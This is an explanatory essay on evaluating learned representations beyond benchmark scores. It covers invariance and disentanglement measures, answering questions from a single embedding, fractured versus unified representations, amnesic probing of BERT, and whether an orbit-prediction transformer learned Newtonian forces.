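Two hypothetical encoders turn photographs of animals into vectors. Encoder A gives a photograph of an owl the vector (0.8, 0.85, 0.3), whose numbers represent flight, night activity and brightness. Encoder B gives it (0.8, 0.85), but brightening a photograph lowers B's second number. On the original photographs, a threshold of 0.5 on the second number identifies the night animals perfectly for both encoders. Brightening the owl's photograph by 0.4 changes A's vector to (0.8, 0.85, 0.7), so the owl still counts as a night animal. The same change turns B's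 vector into (0.8, 0.45), and the owl no longer counts as a night animal because the second number is below the threshold.

### Four structural measures

*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues, 2025) measures four properties that can reveal differences in what embeddings with similar scores represent. Each property concerns a factor, such as brightness, that the evaluator can change in the input.

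Informativeness is an ordinary probe score that measures how well a small probe can predict the factor from the embedding. A probe can read brightness directly from A's third number. With B, a dark photograph of a day animal and a bright photograph of a night animal can have the same second number, so a probe can't reliably separate the two causes.

Invariance is how little the embedding changes when the factor changes, measured by the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after. Neither A nor B is invariant to brightness, but A would be if we removed its third number.

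Equivariance means that the embedding moves in a predictable way. An encoder E is equivariant to a change T if some operation T′ on the vectors matches it:

E(T(x)) = T′(E(x))

When T brightens the photograph by 0.4, T′ adds 0.4 to the third number in A's embedding, while for B it subtracts 0.4 from the second, so both encoders are equivariant. Plachouras and colleagues test for equivariance with two probes. One receives the embeddings from before and after the change and predicts the size of the change. The other receives the original embedding and the size of the change, and predicts the new embedding.

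Two factors are disentangled if changing one doesn't disturb predictions of the other. To test this, the researchers train a probe to predict one factor, change the other, and measure how much worse the predictions get. Brightness and night activity are disentangled in embedding A but not in embedding B.

Among eight speech encoders, Whisper's embeddings gave the most accurate predictions of how fast someone was speaking, and HuBERT's came second. But when the researchers added reverberation, as if the speaker were in an echoing room, Whisper's embeddings stayed fairly stable while HuBERT's changed more. The speaking-rate scores don't show this difference, which would matter to anyone choosing an encoder for recordings made in large halls.

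The two encoders weren't matched exactly on speaking rate, so this is only a loose example of similar scores with different profiles. The invariance measure is also a raw cosine similarity, which would be high for any encoder that places all recordings close together. Comparing it with the similarity between unrelated recordings would make the result more convincing.

Disentanglement varied among image encoders too. DINO kept hue, saturation and brightness well separated, while I-JEPA and an ordinary vision transformer separated them poorly. With SimCLR, changing the brightness made predictions of saturation inaccurate, but changing the saturation had little effect on predictions of brightness.

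In the equivariance tests, speech encoders that scored better on speaking rate tended to be worse when a probe had to predict the new embedding of a sped-up or slowed-down recording. Plachouras and colleagues suggest that grouping recordings tightly by rate makes the embedding space less smooth. But if an encoder ignores speaking rate, its embedding barely changes when the recording's speed does, and the probe can succeed by copying the original vector. A high score on this test may therefore mean that the embedding lacks information about speaking rate.

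Whether each of the last three properties is desirable depends on the task. For example, someone who studies concert hall acoustics needs embeddings that change with reverberation. The factors are deliberately simple, so the results show that encoders differ in how they organize colour and sound, but whether they also differ in how they organize more complex meanings has not been tested.

### Answering questions from one vector

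Two embeddings with equal retrieval scores can also differ in how much of the input they retain beyond the details that distinguish the items. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having a language model answer questions about a picture from its embedding alone.

Each of the seven frozen encoders has its own decoder, trained starting from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. An adapter converts the embedding into a vector of the kind the decoder normally receives for one token of text. The decoder receives this vector and the written question, but not the image. All the decoders were trained on the same set of about 738,000 conversations about images.

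The test has 900 questions, divided equally between natural images, text in scenes (such as signs) and documents (such as charts and receipts). The researchers kept only questions that Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, had answered correctly from the image. They tested embeddings made from the image alone and embeddings made from the image and question together. The last column of the table gives scores on MMEB-V2, a benchmark in which embeddings have to rank the right item above other candidates:

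| Encoder | Image only | Image and question | MMEB-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 28.3 | 5.0 | – |
| SigLIP | 30.6 | 22.0 | – |
| Embed-RL-2B | 29.2 | 45.9 | 66.8 |
| VLM2Vec-V2 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 57.5 |
| UME-R1-2B | 31.2 | 51.5 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 32.9 | 44.9 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 33.2 | 65.6 | 77.8 |

Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that receives the image itself, scored 84.3.

A decoder can answer some questions by guessing, so the researchers also gave it the wrong inputs. For the image-only test they used the 2B version of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, and for the joint test the 8B version:

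| Input to the decoder | Score |
|---|---|
| **Image only (2B)** | |
| Correct embedding | 32.9 |
| Embedding of another image | 21.1 |
| All zeros | 20.3 |
| No embedding, decoder trained on text alone | 22.0 |
| **Image and question (8B)** | |
| Correct embedding | 65.6 |
| Made with another image | 22.6 |
| Made with a blank image | 22.0 |
| Made with the wrong question | 25.6 |

The decoder clearly uses the embedding, but the image-only vector adds just 11 points to what it can do without one. The model that sees the image is 62 points above the same level. On this rough comparison, the vector supplies less than a fifth of what the picture can add. (The comparison is rough because the reference model is larger than the decoder and had different training.)

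The best image-only scores were 62.7 on natural images, 23.7 on text in scenes and 15.2 on documents. These scores fit the idea that a single vector preserves the general scene better than exact words and numbers. But more than half of the natural-image questions come from MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score well there.

Despite its much higher scores, the joint embedding seems to be closer to a compressed answer than to a fuller record of the image. In one example, the decoder had to name the colour of a basketball player's jersey, but the encoder had received a question about another player's number. The decoder answered "14". In the three other mismatched examples that Li and colleagues show, the decoder also answered the encoder's question instead of its own. With the wrong question, the 8B encoder scored 25.6, lower than the 33.2 it reached with no question.

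A low score also doesn't prove that information is missing. CLIP scored 28.3 with its image vector alone and 5.0 when the decoder also received a vector for the question. Adding a vector can't remove anything from the first one, so the readout must have failed. Like any estimate of usable information, these scores depend on the readout. A decoder almost three times as large added about two points, and in an earlier experiment the scores kept rising as the researchers added training data, up to the full set.

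The clearest disagreement between two evaluations comes from the comparison with MMEB-V2. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B beats UME-R1-2B by more than 13 points at ranking but loses to it by more than six at joint question answering. Uncertainty from the choice of test questions would not easily explain the second gap, but the researchers trained each decoder only once, so a rerun might change it. They also cite reversals in the image-only scores, but these are much weaker evidence because each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, and one reversal rests on a difference of 0.05.

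### The same picture drawn in two ways

Networks with very different internal representations can also produce similar outputs. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call a representation "fractured" when a network handles one regularity with separate mechanisms, and "entangled" when things that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce both faults.

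A small function shows what fracture means. One network calculates |x| once and multiplies it by a weight k. Another uses separate weights for positive and negative inputs:

a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x)

If k, a and b are all 1, both networks output |x| for every x, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Changing k to 2 makes the first network's V-shaped graph steeper on both sides, but changing a to 2 makes the second network's graph lopsided, because that network has no single weight that controls the slope on both sides.

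Kumar and colleagues found something similar in networks that draw pictures. Their examples come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing which ones would have offspring. A small network draws each image by computing each pixel's colour from its position. They took a network that draws a skull, then used gradient descent, the usual method, to train another network of the same design from random weights until it drew practically the same skull.

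Each unit in these networks has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display it as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, but in the trained network the pictures are irregular patchworks and the symmetry appears only at the output.

They then changed one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, it distorted the picture without any recognizable pattern. The published examples are a selection from the full set, which the researchers also released. To check whether the trained network might be well organized along directions that don't match its individual units, they also changed many weights at once in random directions. This still produced meaningful variations for the Picbreeder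 network and disorder for the trained one.

This difference matters when training continues. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained such networks on one part of a picture, first towards a changed version and then back to the original. After 30 rounds, they checked how closely the rest of the picture still matched the original. The Picbreeder networks preserved it best on four tasks that suited their organization, but all the networks did badly when the change was an X painted on one side of the skull.

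The Picbreeder networks had an advantage because the changed versions in the four tasks came from varying their own weights. When an image-editing model supplied the changes, the skull network at first drifted more than the others in pixel error and did better than them only after dozens of rounds. The best evidence that organization itself matters is another experiment, in which Lehman and Stanley trained new networks to copy the Picbreeder networks' internal distances. This reduced forgetting in three of the four tasks.

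It is much less certain whether any of this applies to large models. Each picture network learned a single image, while a large model sees the same regularity in many forms, which favours learning one shared representation of it. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They accept that more data may have unified its counting, but suggest that the fracture could also remain, hidden by better coverage of the examples. Behaviour alone can't show whether the fracture remains if failures count as evidence for it but successes don't count as evidence against it.

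A method that improves the internals of large models would provide a better test. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the internal activity of a first one, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress. A small transformer trained this way reached 99% accuracy on unseen modular division problems after a median of 8,000 steps, compared with 98,000 for the baseline. All the baseline runs eventually reached 99% too, so the method changed how quickly the network generalized. The experiments didn't include large language models.

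Fracture inside the encoder may not matter to someone who uses only frozen embeddings. If two encoders produce the same vector as each other for every input that person uses, no readout can distinguish them, even if their earlier layers differ. The difference matters when someone fine-tunes the encoder or uses it on inputs where the two produce different vectors.

### Removing what a probe can find

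Embeddings with similar scores may also differ in whether the model uses the information that a probe can extract. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed an early test of this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed a property from a model's vectors and checked whether the model's predictions got worse.

They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's vectors and removed the directions it relied on. They repeated this on what remained until new classifiers did barely better than always guessing the most common label. Then they fed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

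Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. The table gives all results as percentages:

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
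| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could find phrase starts much more often than guessing would, but removing this information didn't hurt word prediction at all. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it badly, and the random control shows that losing directions explains only a little of that drop. So BERT seems to have relied on the part of speech at this point but not on phrase starts, although a probe could find both.

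The figure for grammatical relations only weakly supports Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that these relations are important for word prediction. The method removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

The task was also unusually easy, because the word BERT had to predict was in its input. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was about 57% before they removed any information. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it by less than a percentage point, while removing part-of-speech information lowered it to 33.3%, so the contrast remained.

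Like LEACE, this method can leave nonlinear traces, which the model might still use. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as the researchers suggest, and no longer needed them at the end.

### Good predictions of orbits, bad predictions of forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test how a model generalizes when it learns something new. Their "inductive bias probe" starts with a proposed description of the world's state, such as the position of the pieces in a game. They fine-tune the model on many small datasets whose answers depend only on that state. If the model has learned this description, its answers should match for inputs that share a state and usually differ for inputs that don't.

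Their main example is a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

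The force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for formulas that matched them, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five didn't include the distance. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

The test may be harder than it seems, because the force on a light planet depends on the planet's mass but its orbit hardly does. Training a model to predict orbits therefore does little to make it represent the planet's mass. That could explain an error in the strength of the force, but it doesn't explain formulas that leave out distance.

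Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with Othello, a board game. They trained five kinds of model on sequences of moves, and the models' top predictions were legal moves about 90% of the time. Training generally made the models treat sequences that led to the same board more alike, as it should. But it also made them treat different boards more alike, especially boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had apparently kept what it needed to predict the next move and lost other details.

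Vafa and colleagues' measure differs from ordinary probing, which had already shown that the board can be decoded from such models' internal vectors. They argue that several descriptions may be decodable from the same vectors, so decoding one doesn't show which the model will rely on for a new task. Models that did better on the measure were also better at learning to answer new questions about the board.

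A reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), suggests that an orbit model can learn a real regularity other than Newton's. After changing how the model represented positions, the researchers found that it fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. The model became Newtonian only when they limited it to the last two positions, which are enough to work out a planet's position and velocity. Both versions can predict orbits, but only the Newtonian one represents the forces. So failing a test based on Newton's law doesn't mean a model has learned no structure, and a seemingly minor training choice can determine which structure it learns.

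### What would count as understanding?

Some researchers take differences like these to show that understanding requires more than separating classes. Many internal arrangements can separate the same classes, but they don't all help answer the same further questions or perform the same new tasks. Kumar and colleagues compare this with two students who both excel in a mathematics olympiad, though only one later discovers anything new.

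Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, sets a stricter standard by requiring that an intelligent system be able to build explanations of what would change, and what would stay the same, if someone intervened. A falling barometer helps to predict rain, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't cause any. A system that had learned only the correlation could forecast the weather well and still wrongly expect rain after someone pushed the needle. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how far current models fall short of this standard.

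The opposing view is that "understanding" can only mean succeeding at enough varied tasks. We usually judge whether a student understands fractions by setting different kinds of problems, without examining the student's brain. Kumar and colleagues consider a similar objection, that if a network's image of a skull looks right, the network's internal construction doesn't matter. They reply that this construction affects what the network can learn or create next.

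That reply is right about the picture networks, but someone with the opposing view can accept most of it. Learning a new task without forgetting an old one, answering questions from a vector, and predicting a force are also kinds of success. On this view, the orbit model fell short because it couldn't do something that a system that understood gravity should be able to do, and its internals matter only because they explain why it failed.

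The harder problem for this view is deciding when a model has succeeded on enough kinds of task. The orbit model had succeeded on many unfamiliar solar systems before anyone tested it on forces, but those successes were all on the same kind of task. Testing it on more orbits would have made the score more precise without revealing the weakness. Evidence about a model's internals can help by suggesting which new kind of task is likely to expose a failure, even if understanding is ultimately a matter of performance.

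Thomas's standard is also awkward to apply to an embedding by itself. The vector for a photograph of a barometer doesn't predict anything until someone attaches a readout, so a test about pushing the needle could only evaluate the encoder and readout together.
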